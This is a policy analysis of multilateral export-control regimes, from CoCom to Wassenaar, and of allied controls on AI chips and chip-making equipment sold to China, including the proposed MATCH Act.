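American aid helps explain why governments joined CoCom, but not why they stayed after the mid-1950s. American technology gave the United States influence for longer, because many European products contained American parts or were made under American licences. By the 1980s Japanese and European firms had caught up in many fields, but members still tightened their controls.

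The theory that a common threat held CoCom together fits the dates better. Members accepted the longest list of restricted exports during the Korean War, asked for thousands of exceptions during the détente of the 1970s and restored some discipline after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. In June 1990, seven months after the Berlin Wall fell, they agreed to replace the industrial list with a shorter one. CoCom ended less than three years after the Soviet Union broke up. Its weaker successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gave members no veto over one another's sales.

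Fear of the Soviet Union probably would not have held CoCom together if the embargo had cost its members much. Trade with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, made up at most 10 percent of members' total trade, and the fairly narrow list of restricted goods covered only part of that. Lind and Mastanduno think CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when Washington had largely accepted the narrower European view of what to restrict. Exceptions also helped, because a government with one valuable contract at stake could ask for permission to export instead of leaving CoCom.

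Some members also had their own uses for CoCom. West German officials thought it made Japan more careful about selling to Eastern Europe. Japan could cite the list when China asked for ships or aircraft that Tokyo did not want to sell.

Secrecy helped CoCom last because it spared governments a public argument they might have lost. Italy's Communist Party won nearly a third of the vote in the late 1970s, and Italian governments preferred not to discuss their membership in CoCom. West German officials believed that CoCom would collapse if parliaments had to ratify it, since France would not acknowledge it publicly. A treaty is therefore not always the best way for democracies to make promises to each other. It is harder to abandon than an informal arrangement, but some governments will make a commitment only if they don't have to defend it in parliament.

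### Which of these conditions does frontier AI share?

The supply of AI chips is at least as concentrated among American allies and partners as advanced technology was during the Cold War. This is the strongest similarity to CoCom's situation, and most of the other conditions that helped CoCom last are weaker today.

CoCom's members belonged to alliances formed against the Soviet Union, which had forces in the middle of Germany. China, by contrast, worries Japan much more than it worries the Netherlands, and Lind and Mastanduno point out that South Korea and Taiwan also fear provoking China. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Its companies have learned from foreign technology far more successfully than Soviet factories did, so a partner country may expect an embargo on China to lose its value sooner than CoCom's did.

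Partners also have no weekly meeting at which they must ask before selling. Washington has mostly negotiated with one government at a time, and Chinese firms stockpiled equipment between the American announcement and the partners' own rules. Lind and Mastanduno nevertheless advise against a new CoCom, because a formal regime would force countries that depend on China to choose sides openly. CoCom avoided much of that problem by remaining informal, but quiet coordination would be harder now because the chip companies are among the most valuable in the world and investors follow every change in their licences.

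Limiting the export control list to a few chips and machines is the condition that governments can most easily choose for themselves. They would have to keep the list short during crises, when American officials have usually wanted longer lists.

India's position in a frontier AI regime would be new, since it never belonged to CoCom. In 1987 the National Academies listed India, Singapore and Brazil among the industrialising countries through which the Soviet Union might obtain controlled technology. CoCom approached such countries in the 1980s, but collectively it offered them no economic benefit for cooperating and no real penalty for refusing. The United States separately offered faster licensing, but by late 1990 only Switzerland and Finland had received almost all of the available benefits.

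## What happened when export-control groups took in more diverse members?

Unlike CoCom's members, the members of today's export-control groups have no common enemy. Russia belongs to three of the four main groups. India, which the National Academies once listed as a route through which controlled technology might reach the Soviet Union, also belongs to three of the four. The history of these groups gives some idea of how shared control lists fare when members want different things.

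### The four groups

All four groups are informal, and their members apply the rules through national law. Each group keeps a list of goods that need a licence, and many non-members also follow these lists, according to a June 2026 backgrounder by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Three of the groups have a no-undercut rule, under which members promise not to approve a sale that another member has refused, at least without consulting that member first.

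| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Australia Group | Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1975 | 1985 | 1987 | 1996 |
| Purpose | Keep nuclear exports out of weapons programmes | Keep exports out of chemical and biological weapons programmes | Limit missiles and drones that can carry weapons of mass destruction | Prevent destabilising build-ups of conventional arms and dual-use goods |
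| Members | 48, including Russia and China but not India | 42 states and the EU, including India but not Russia or China | 35, including Russia and India but not China | 42, including Russia and India but not China |
| Decisions | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| No-undercut rule | Consult first | Consult first | Consult first | None; report the sale afterwards |
| Information shared | Refusals, weapons programmes of concern | Refusals, suspicious purchases | Refusals, suspicious shipments | Refusals, some approved sales, arms deliveries |
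| Known failures | Missed Iraq's purchases before 1992; China sold Pakistan reactors despite objections | German firms sold Syria chemicals usable for sarin in the 2000s | North Korea and Iran built missiles anyway | Russia has blocked new controls since 2022 |

BIS's *Missile Technology FAQs* explain how the no-undercut rule works. When the United States refuses a licence for a listed item, it notifies the other members, who consult it before selling the same or a similar item to the same buyer. They can still make the sale after consulting.

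The Wassenaar Arrangement requires less of its members. Its *Basic Documents* (2015) let a member approve a sale that another member has refused within the past three years, provided it tells the others within 60 days. The buyer may already have the goods by then, whereas in CoCom any member could have blocked the sale. The notice is required only for the more sensitive dual-use items. According to the Arms Control Association, members have never agreed on which countries are "states of concern".

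Russia is only partly responsible for this weakness. In November 1993, CoCom's 17 governments decided to close it because they thought its East-West focus was out of date. Russia joined the talks on a successor only in September 1995. In June 1995, it had promised the United States that it would sign no new arms contracts with Iran, which helped it gain membership in the new group. Russia withdrew the promise in 2000 and remained a member.

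### India's path from target to chair

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year. In its own history of these events, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) refers to India only as "a non-nuclear-weapon State".

The group published its guidelines in 1978 and then did very little until 1991. After Iraq was found to have used unlisted dual-use goods in a secret weapons programme, members added a dual-use list and the no-undercut rule in 1992. They also agreed to supply nuclear materials and equipment only to countries that accepted full-scope safeguards, meaning international inspection of all their nuclear activities. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty were exempt. India had a weapons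 programme that it would not open to inspectors, so the safeguards requirement shut it out of most nuclear trade.

India objected to the treaty on principle, because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bars everyone else from having them. India tested again in 1998. But its power reactors were running short of uranium, and the United States wanted a closer partnership. In 2005 the two governments announced a plan for civilian nuclear cooperation, and in September 2008 the suppliers' group exempted India from the full-scope rule.

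In return, India agreed to separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities and open the civilian ones, including 14 of 22 power reactors, to inspection. It promised to continue its voluntary halt to testing and to align its export controls with those of the suppliers' group and the MTCR. It refused to sign the treaty, accept a legally binding test ban, stop producing material for weapons or open its military sites. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand opposed the exemption until the last days of the talks. Critics warned that it would reward a country for staying outside the treaty, and Pakistan wanted the same treatment. India got the fuel it needed, and by 2015 even Canada was selling it uranium.

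In 2010 President Obama backed Indian membership of all four export-control groups. India joined the MTCR in 2016, after Italy dropped an objection that press reports linked to India's detention of two Italian marines. It joined Wassenaar in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, Wassenaar members must belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty or act in accordance with it, so India could join without signing the treaty. India chaired Wassenaar's plenary in 2023.

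India applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, but China has blocked it, arguing that members should have signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India had the same nuclear record when it joined the other three export-control groups. The difference was that China had no veto in those groups. SIPRI reports that China's applications to the three groups stalled over concerns about its exports, and India can now help keep China out of them.

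Membership brings few material benefits. The MTCR states that joining does not entitle a country to another member's technology. The United States gave India the larger reward in 2018, when it let American firms export many dual-use goods there without individual licences, on terms similar to those for NATO allies. The United States can withdraw this club benefit on its own.

India has not joined Western sanctions on Russia, and in October 2024 the United States sanctioned more than a dozen Indian firms that it accused of supplying Russia's war effort. Staying out of the sanctions is consistent with India's export-control commitments, because the four groups list goods and dangerous uses without naming an enemy. Wassenaar's founding text says the arrangement "will not be directed against any state". India's case is therefore a good precedent for shared rules on dangerous AI exports, but a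 weak one for a promise to deny chips to China.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. CoCom had treated it as a military technology, and Wassenaar took over CoCom's controls just as companies and ordinary people began using encryption for shopping and email. The main disagreement was among democracies. American officials feared that their police and intelligence agencies would no longer be able to read messages, so for much of the 1990s they promoted products that kept a spare key for the authorities. Germany and the Nordic countries were more inclined to see strong encryption as protection for privacy and commerce, while France restricted its use even at home.

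The members compromised in December 1998. They lifted controls on products with keys of up to 56 bits, and on mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits, but kept controls on stronger ones. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 64-bit key takes 256 times as long to find by trial and error as a 56-bit one. In July 1998, a machine costing less than $250,000 had found a 56-bit key in under three days. The American negotiator presented the agreement as a gain for American software firms, whose foreign competitors would now face similar limits.

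During 1999 France lifted most of its domestic restrictions on encryption, and Germany declared its support for strong encryption. In January 2000 the United States, under pressure from its own software industry, allowed exports of most retail encryption products of any strength after a technical review. Wassenaar removed the 64-bit limit that December, though it never took encryption off its control list entirely. Differing values explain why the governments argued, but the limit would probably have failed anyway, because competent programmers in almost any country could write strong encryption and there was no chokepoint like ASML's.

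### Surveillance tools after 2013

During the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists and activists found that European companies had sold surveillance equipment to governments such as Libya's. In December 2013 Wassenaar added two types of product to its list: tools for secretly breaking into computers and phones, proposed by Britain, and systems for large-scale monitoring of internet traffic, proposed by France. Wassenaar's stated purposes concern military build-ups and terrorism and do not mention human rights. Russia agreed to the additions without needing to share the European motive, much as Sunstein's judges can agree on a case for different reasons.

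Applying the controls was harder. The EU applied them at the end of 2014. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule, and security researchers concluded that they might need a licence to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its software. The controls covered technology for developing intrusion tools, and that technology can look much like the information researchers exchange to fix flaws. After more than 200 comments, many of them hostile, the department shelved the draft, and American negotiators asked Wassenaar to change the text. In December 2017 the members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. The American rule took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

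The first version could have made computers less secure, so it would be unfair to call this delay simple defection. Controls on frontier models that find software flaws will face the same problem, because defenders need those models too.

Governments that adopted the controls promptly also used them differently. Under the same control list, Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015, then revoked it in 2016 after leaked files exposed its dealings with repressive governments.

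The EU tried to make human rights a more explicit ground for refusing export licences. In 2016 the Commission proposed its own control list for surveillance technology, but several member states feared that European firms would lose sales to competitors elsewhere. The compromise, in the EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation, requires a licence even for unlisted cyber-surveillance products if the authorities tell the exporter that the products may be intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that discovers such a risk itself must notify the authorities. National officials still decide, so a company may get different answers in different member states. But the EU could act on its concern for human rights without persuading the United States or Russia to share it.

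### Russia's veto since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 put it at war with another Wassenaar member. It had a strong incentive to block controls on technology useful to its army, and the consensus rule allowed it to. The issue brief *Export Controls Beyond Security* describes frequent Russian vetoes and reports that Russia has used the group's exchanges to gather intelligence. Russia has also kept out new members, including Montenegro, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control*.

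The other members can't simply expel Russia. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* points out that Wassenaar has no expulsion procedure and that creating one would need Russia's agreement. Closing the group and founding another would be risky because many countries' laws rely on Wassenaar's lists. Some European governments also fear that a new group would openly target China.

Instead, like-minded governments have put matching controls into their own laws. In 2024, France, Britain, Canada, Italy, Japan and Norway, among others, introduced national controls on quantum computers, advanced chip technology or both. The United States adopted similar controls that September, but let American firms ship listed items without a licence to countries with equivalent rules. Exports to most other destinations still need a licence. CSIS counts eleven countries that qualified at first (nine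 in Europe, plus Japan and Australia) and 24 technologies, though not every country qualified for every technology. India, South Korea and Taiwan did not qualify at first.

The EU's common list may include only controls that member states have accepted in the international groups or by treaty, so a Russian veto in Vienna could keep new controls off the list. National lists were a poor substitute because goods move freely within the EU, so a firm could send a machine from a strict member state to a lax one and export it from there. Member states may apply one another's national lists but don't have to. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) describes the latest collection of these lists.

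The EU's member states accepted the commitments without waiting for Wassenaar to adopt them. On 23 May 2025 all 27 told the Commission that they had done so, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 8 September 2025 added the blocked items on that basis. It was the first annual update to go beyond what the groups had agreed, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*.

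A second such update took effect on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) lists additions that include equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography and single-wafer cleaning, and The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) mentions some advanced computing chips. Britain announced controls in the same fields in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026). Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026) reports that ministers laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November and planned for them to take effect on 1 December.

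Wassenaar members still agree on controls for less contentious goods. In December 2025 they updated entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes and removed controls on some temperature sensors, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They planned to meet again in December 2026. SIPRI also credits the group with hosting the discussions of quantum computers and chips that governments later turned into national controls. But the United States has become less involved. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings.

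No single government can veto matching controls, and Taiwan can adopt them without signing a treaty. But they align control lists rather than decisions about individual sales, so they would have given partners no say over the H200 sales to China. The American exception does not require a partner to consult Washington before selling to a buyer Washington has turned down. In that respect the arrangement resembles Wassenaar more than the three older groups.

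### Size, values or one hostile member?

All four groups have grown and become more diverse, and SIPRI (2019) recorded complaints that this made consensus harder to reach. A simple calculation suggests that one hostile member is a bigger problem than size. If each government independently has a 1 percent chance of objecting to a proposal, a group of 17 will adopt 84 percent of proposals and a group of 42 will adopt 66 percent. But if one of the 17 objects to four out of five proposals, the group will adopt only 17 percent. The objection rates are invented, and real governments don't decide independently, but Wassenaar's trouble since 2022 looks much more like the case with one hostile member.

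The Australia Group supports this reading. It is about as large as Wassenaar and includes India, Mexico and Turkey, but not Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it was the only one of the four export-control groups to condemn Russia strongly, as SIPRI noted in its review of that year.

Differences in values did less harm. The members argued for years about encryption and surveillance tools, but they agreed on rules and revised those that worked badly. India's entry has caused no publicly known deadlock, though members' discussions are confidential, so outsiders might not hear of one. The danger seems to come from a member whose interests turn against the group's purpose after it has joined, which is hard to predict when it is admitted. In 1995, for example, many Western governments hoped that Russia was becoming a democracy and a partner.

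Narrow purposes have helped only up to a point. Russia has also used its veto in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the MTCR, and the EU's 2026 update included decisions from the other three groups but none from the MTCR. Powerful members have also bent narrow rules. China sold reactors to Pakistan, and the United States led the campaign for India's exemption. In 2020 the United States began treating some large drones as less sensitive than the MTCR's categories implied. Critics cited by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thought this weakened the regime.

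The older core rules have survived all this, probably because most governments, including Russia's, don't want more countries to have nuclear weapons or long-range missiles. Precise wording also makes exceptions easier to see. India's 2008 waiver was clearly an exception, because the rule required inspection of all nuclear activities and India had refused it. But Wassenaar's members have never agreed on what makes a transfer "destabilising", so a government accused of approving such a transfer can deny that it was destabilising.

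## How far have allies followed the United States on chips and chip-making equipment?

Japan and the Netherlands now restrict most of the advanced chip-making machines that the United States wants to keep out of China. They adopted their rules months after Washington did, and they still let their companies maintain machines in Chinese factories that American firms are barred from servicing. South Korea has largely left control of its memory chips to American law. Almost all of this happened outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia has a veto.

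### From Washington's rules to allied ones

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if the work involved nothing American-made. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* quotes a US official who admitted that the controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

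In January 2023 the American, Japanese and Dutch governments reached an understanding but never published it. Japan and the Netherlands announced their own controls in March but did not enforce them until July and September, respectively. Chinese chipmakers used the interval to stock up. In June and July 2023 China imported $5 billion of chip-making equipment, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. These sales broke no rules, so the problem was the delay before enforcement rather than defection by the allies.

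The American controls also had a gap in those months. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on one of them, the H800. The United States tightened the limits in October 2023.

| Government | What it controls | In force from | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI chips, equipment and Americans' help to advanced factories; high-bandwidth memory since December 2024 | October 2022 | Case-by-case licences for H200-class chips since January 2026 |
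| Japan | 23 types of equipment | July 2023 | Firms may still service machines in advanced Chinese factories |
| Netherlands | Newer lithography machines; two older models since September 2024; more inspection tools since April 2025 | September 2023 | Firms may still service machines in advanced Chinese factories |
| South Korea | Goods on the international groups' lists | Various dates | No match for the American memory controls by early 2025 |
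| Taiwan | Strategic goods sold to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, among others | June 2025 for these two | Orders through front companies |

Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export-control list after analysts in 2024 found a processor made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI product. TSMC cut off the Chinese customer that had ordered the processor.

### Older machines and the people who maintain them

The Dutch government has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019. It disagrees with Washington about immersion machines, an older type that uses deep ultraviolet light and prints finer lines by putting water between the lens and the silicon. A factory can print even finer patterns with these machines if it exposes the same layer several times. This is slow and wastes more chips, but the Chinese chipmaker SMIC made an advanced processor for a Huawei phone this way in 2023.

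The first Dutch rule left out two older models of immersion lithography machines. In October 2023 the United States claimed the right to license their export to advanced Chinese factories. Eleven months later the Dutch government followed the American rule but took over the licensing decisions.

Servicing is still in dispute. China has imported hundreds of immersion lithography machines from the Netherlands, and they need constant servicing, according to the *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) from the Vandenberg Coalition, an American advocacy group. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are barred from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese factories, but the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron are not. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff in the factories to calibrate machines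 and replace parts. Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without these staff.

ChinaTalk is more doubtful about a ban on servicing. Most of the service engineers are Chinese citizens hired in China, so the factories could employ them directly if ASML and Tokyo Electron left. Parts would be harder to replace, though Chinese firms could probably supply some of them, including certain light sources. Chinese etching and deposition tools are already close to the level advanced production requires, but Chinese lithography tools are not. A servicing ban would therefore do the most damage to China's lithography, while a similar ban on Tokyo Electron's etching tools might mainly help the company's Chinese competitors. Japan thus has more reason than the Netherlands to think it would be giving up business for little gain in security.

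### How American law reaches foreign factories

The United States can also control goods that other countries make. Its Foreign Direct Product Rule requires an American licence to send a foreign-made product to certain destinations if the product, or the equipment that made it, is a direct product of American technology. In December 2024 Washington extended the rule to foreign chip-making tools that contain any American-origin chip. A chip counts as American-origin if American machines helped make it, a definition that CSIS says covers effectively every chip in the world.

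The December rule exempted Japan and the Netherlands, among other countries, but not South Korea. American law therefore restricts high-bandwidth memory even when a Korean company ships it from South Korea, although Seoul might gain an exemption by adopting equivalent controls. Samsung and SK Hynix also need American permission to bring new tools into their large factories in China. In 2025 Washington withdrew their open-ended permission and later replaced it with yearly licences.

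An exemption is an unusual club benefit because it brings a country little revenue. The country earns it by blocking roughly the same sales that Washington would have blocked anyway. In return, it gets to decide on licences itself, which matters most to a government that cares about strategic autonomy. That probably explains why the Dutch wanted to license the two older models themselves.

ASML could not ignore American law as easily as European firms did in the 1982 pipeline dispute, because it makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego.

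### Do allies lack the law or the will?

CSIS compared the legal powers of the United States and its partners and found that all of them can require export licences for particular chips and machines outside the international export-control groups. The Dutch relied on an article of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation that allows national controls for public security. Japan used a 1949 foreign trade law.

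The allies' other powers are much narrower. The United States keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that need special permission to receive American goods. The EU has no equivalent list under its export controls and has to use sanctions instead, while Japan's list covers only organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Allies can also restrict unlisted goods and technical services, but mostly where these would support such weapons. The United States avoided a similar limit on services by deciding that help with advanced chips in China "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction, an interpretation its allies have not accepted.

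These gaps matter because companies can rearrange their business to get around controls that simply list goods. When Japan tightened controls on chip chemicals going to South Korea in 2019, some Japanese firms legally moved production to their subsidiaries there, which defeated much of the controls' purpose.

CSIS concludes that weak legal authority cannot fully explain why allies lag behind. Existing laws were enough once Japan and the Netherlands decided to act. Japan also chose not to review licence applications under a presumption of denial, so some machines that need a licence may still reach China. The main obstacles to controlling equipment sales are therefore willingness and enforcement. Servicing is a harder legal problem because governments would need a power over their companies' work abroad that many allies have only for weapons programmes.

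### Did allied firms take American business?

In October 2025, the US House committee on competition with China found that the five leading makers of chip-making equipment had $38 billion in sales in China in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. The companies' annual reports show that they also became more dependent on China.

| Company | Home country | China's share of revenue, 2022 | China's share of revenue, 2024 |
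|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | United States | 28% | 37% |
| Lam Research | United States | 31% | 42% |
| KLA | United States | 29% | 43% |
| ASML | Netherlands | 14% | 36% |

These figures are for financial years, which end in June or October for the American companies. Tokyo Electron's share rose from about a quarter in the year to March 2023 to more than 40 percent the following year.

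American sales to China rose, which would not have happened if allied firms had simply taken the orders that American firms had to refuse. Applied Materials sold China about $7.3 billion of goods and services in 2022 and $10.1 billion in 2024. Chinese factories were buying older equipment that was still legal and stockpiling machines they feared they would soon be unable to buy.

ASML's sales to China more than tripled, from €2.9 billion to €10.2 billion, but ASML was not replacing American sales, because no American company makes a competing lithography machine. Such backfilling is more likely in etching and deposition, where Tokyo Electron competes with Lam and Applied Materials. Proving it would require sales figures for individual factories, which the companies do not publish. Allied firms have their clearest advantage in servicing. ChinaTalk reports that maintenance work in China can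 bring in up to a quarter of a company's income, and American firms have had to give up the part that comes from advanced factories.

South Korea faced a related choice in 2023, when China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips. Washington reportedly asked Seoul to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from filling the gap. South Korean officials left the decision to the companies. Seoul had never promised to restrain them, and the episode showed how little informal requests can achieve without an agreed no-undercut rule.

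Smuggling is weaker evidence of how far allies have followed the United States, because most of the known cases involve American-designed chips that pass through traders in Asia, and American officials license and track those chips. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken about 140,000 advanced chips into China in the previous year, but its range ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

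### Park's case for sharing the cost

In *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, Park (2026) argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs of its controls if it wants allies to keep cooperating. Allied firms that make memory chips and chip-making tools rely heavily on Chinese customers, so even a government that shares the American goal will face opposition at home. In 2023, some Japanese politicians and business leaders worried that following the United States would provoke China and hurt Japanese firms.

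American supporters of tougher rules think US companies are the ones treated unfairly. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* quotes a sponsor saying that the present arrangement "puts American companies last" because US equipment controls are stricter than those of close allies. The United States also has the most business at stake overall. It produced 41 percent of the value added in chip-making equipment in 2024, compared with 24 percent each for Europe and Japan, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

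Both complaints can be right. American toolmakers have given up work that their competitors kept. But the same loss would hurt the Dutch more, because the US economy is more than twenty times the size of theirs and ASML is by far the most valuable company in the Netherlands.

A proposed US law could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML's gross margin is a little over half, so if the $9 billion were one year's sales, compensating the company for its lost gross profit would cost nearly $5 billion. The cost would be lower if ASML could sell the same machines elsewhere, which seems plausible while chipmakers are rushing to build factories for AI. China accounted for 33 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to AlgeriaTech, and the company has told investors to expect about 20 percent in 2026. Washington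 might therefore find a deal with the Dutch cheaper now than two years ago.

### Minerals and car chips

China's ambassador to the Netherlands had warned that China would not "just swallow" Dutch controls. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their rule, China announced that it would require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands withdrew its controls.

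The threat of Chinese retaliation seems to have had more effect on later American requests. In 2024, while Washington was pressing Japan to restrict servicing of chip-making equipment in China, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic retaliation. Toyota reportedly feared losing minerals it needed to make cars. China had held back rare earths from Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands, and Japan still depended on Chinese supplies, though less than before. Japan did not agree to the servicing restrictions, but protecting Tokyo Electron's income would have been reason enough to refuse even without the threat.

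Allies can also suffer from disputes they did not start. In April 2025 China responded to new American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths to any country. European and Japanese carmakers soon ran short, and Suzuki stopped making one of its models for several days.

Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, caused a more direct confrontation. It makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in enormous numbers. Its owner, Wingtech, was already on the American Entity List, and on 29 September 2025 Washington extended the restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed firms. The next day the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take power over Nexperia's major decisions. Dutch ministers said they feared that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe, and denied acting for the Americans. Court documents later showed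 that US officials had told them in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape the restrictions.

China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of the chips the company made in Europe. Honda halted production at a factory in Mexico, and European carmakers warned that they would soon have to do the same. In November China began to allow exports again, and the United States suspended its new ownership rule for a year as part of a truce with China. The Dutch also suspended their order that month.

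The Dutch had confronted China over a company that American rules were about to affect, and within weeks the United States had traded those rules away. The Netherlands kept its equipment controls, but its ministers learned that China could disrupt European factories with chips costing a few cents, and that they might have no part in the American negotiations that settled such a dispute.

CSIS notes that China has written into law several powers that allies lack, so it can control goods made abroad, list particular companies and restrict almost any use that it thinks endangers its interests. Most allies would have fewer legal tools than China in a trade dispute with it.

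### Washington's own chip sales

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, then let sales resume three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Trump's decision on the more powerful H200 followed in December.

Under the case-by-case policy of January 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200 and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties by 11 May 2026, about a quarter of the number requested. These figures come from a House committee report cited in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military.

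An H200 performs about as many calculations per second as an H100, and the AMD chip performs somewhat more. The approvals therefore covered more compute than Epoch AI's middle estimate of the amount smuggled through 2025, which is equivalent to 660,000 H100s. But the approved chips may not all have been delivered. Nvidia called its shipments limited and said in November it had stopped them.

Selling American chips to China while asking the Dutch to withhold chip-making machines divides the costs badly. Washington takes a fee on H200 sales, while ASML would get nothing for the maintenance contracts it gave up. Martin's findings on sanctions suggest that partners will be less willing to bear their costs because the United States has been reducing its own on chips. Park adds that reports of disagreement inside the administration about chip sales have made American policy less credible. A US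 official could still defend the policy by pointing out that a chip becomes outdated in a few years, whereas a lithography machine can produce chips for much longer, and that Chinese companies have less reason to buy Huawei's chips if they can buy American ones.

American enforcement has been uncertain too. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that its licence requirement covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's newest chips through them for 18 months, although administration officials disagreed about whether the loophole had ever existed. In November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China.

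### Rented computers and copied answers

A Chinese developer that can rent advanced chips over the internet doesn't need to own them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule restricting this on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. Data centres with advanced American chips now need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

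Washington could do this alone because the chips are American, but enforcement will still depend on other countries. An operator in Japan or India that rents compute to a Chinese firm may break American rules without breaking any local law, since most allies control services only when they concern weapons. US officials could refuse the operator more chips, but they would first have to identify the real customer, which is difficult if the customer uses a subsidiary or a reseller. The exception for American buyers may also revive the suspicion that security rules favour American companies.

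Distillation is harder to stop because it requires no restricted hardware from abroad. A developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that a much smaller model trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's R1 model, could solve 73 percent of the problems from an American mathematics competition. A model of the same size trained by trial and error instead solved 47 percent.

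The dispute is about copying other companies' models against their terms of service, not about DeepSeek copying its own model, which it was entitled to do. OpenAI said that same month that it had evidence of DeepSeek copying OpenAI's models in this way. The practice weakens denial controls because the developer gets some of the benefit of compute that another company has already used. But a company that learns mainly from a competitor's answers will find it hard to overtake that competitor.

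Allied export lists cover machines, software and technical information, and a chatbot's answers don't fit easily into any of these categories. Someone training another model on those answers can also open accounts in any country where the developer does business. The best defence is probably for developers to watch for suspicious patterns of use and warn one another. Governments could help by letting them share that information. A country such as India could take part without joining an embargo on China.

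### The MATCH Act

Congress is now considering whether to make allies follow the United States. Members introduced the MATCH Act in the House on 2 April 2026, and the foreign affairs committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

The committee's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would first require US officials to identify chokepoint equipment and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Officials would have 240 days from the law's passage, extendable once by 60 days, to persuade allied suppliers to adopt matching controls on sales and servicing. If an ally did not, the United States would extend its own controls to that ally's equipment. It could lift them once the ally complied, but would have to restore them if the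 ally later weakened its rules, even if only by granting licences more freely.

The extension is a fairly credible punishment because it would close the gap it is meant to penalise. The law would also bind the United States, since a future president could not drop the equipment controls alone while it was in force, which would be five years under the committee's text. But only American officials would judge who had complied, and allies would get no similar power to respond if Washington weakened its controls on chips. The text also forbids using the extension in a way that would harm the "technology leadership" of American firms relative to allied ones, which European officials who suspect a commercial motive could cite as evidence.

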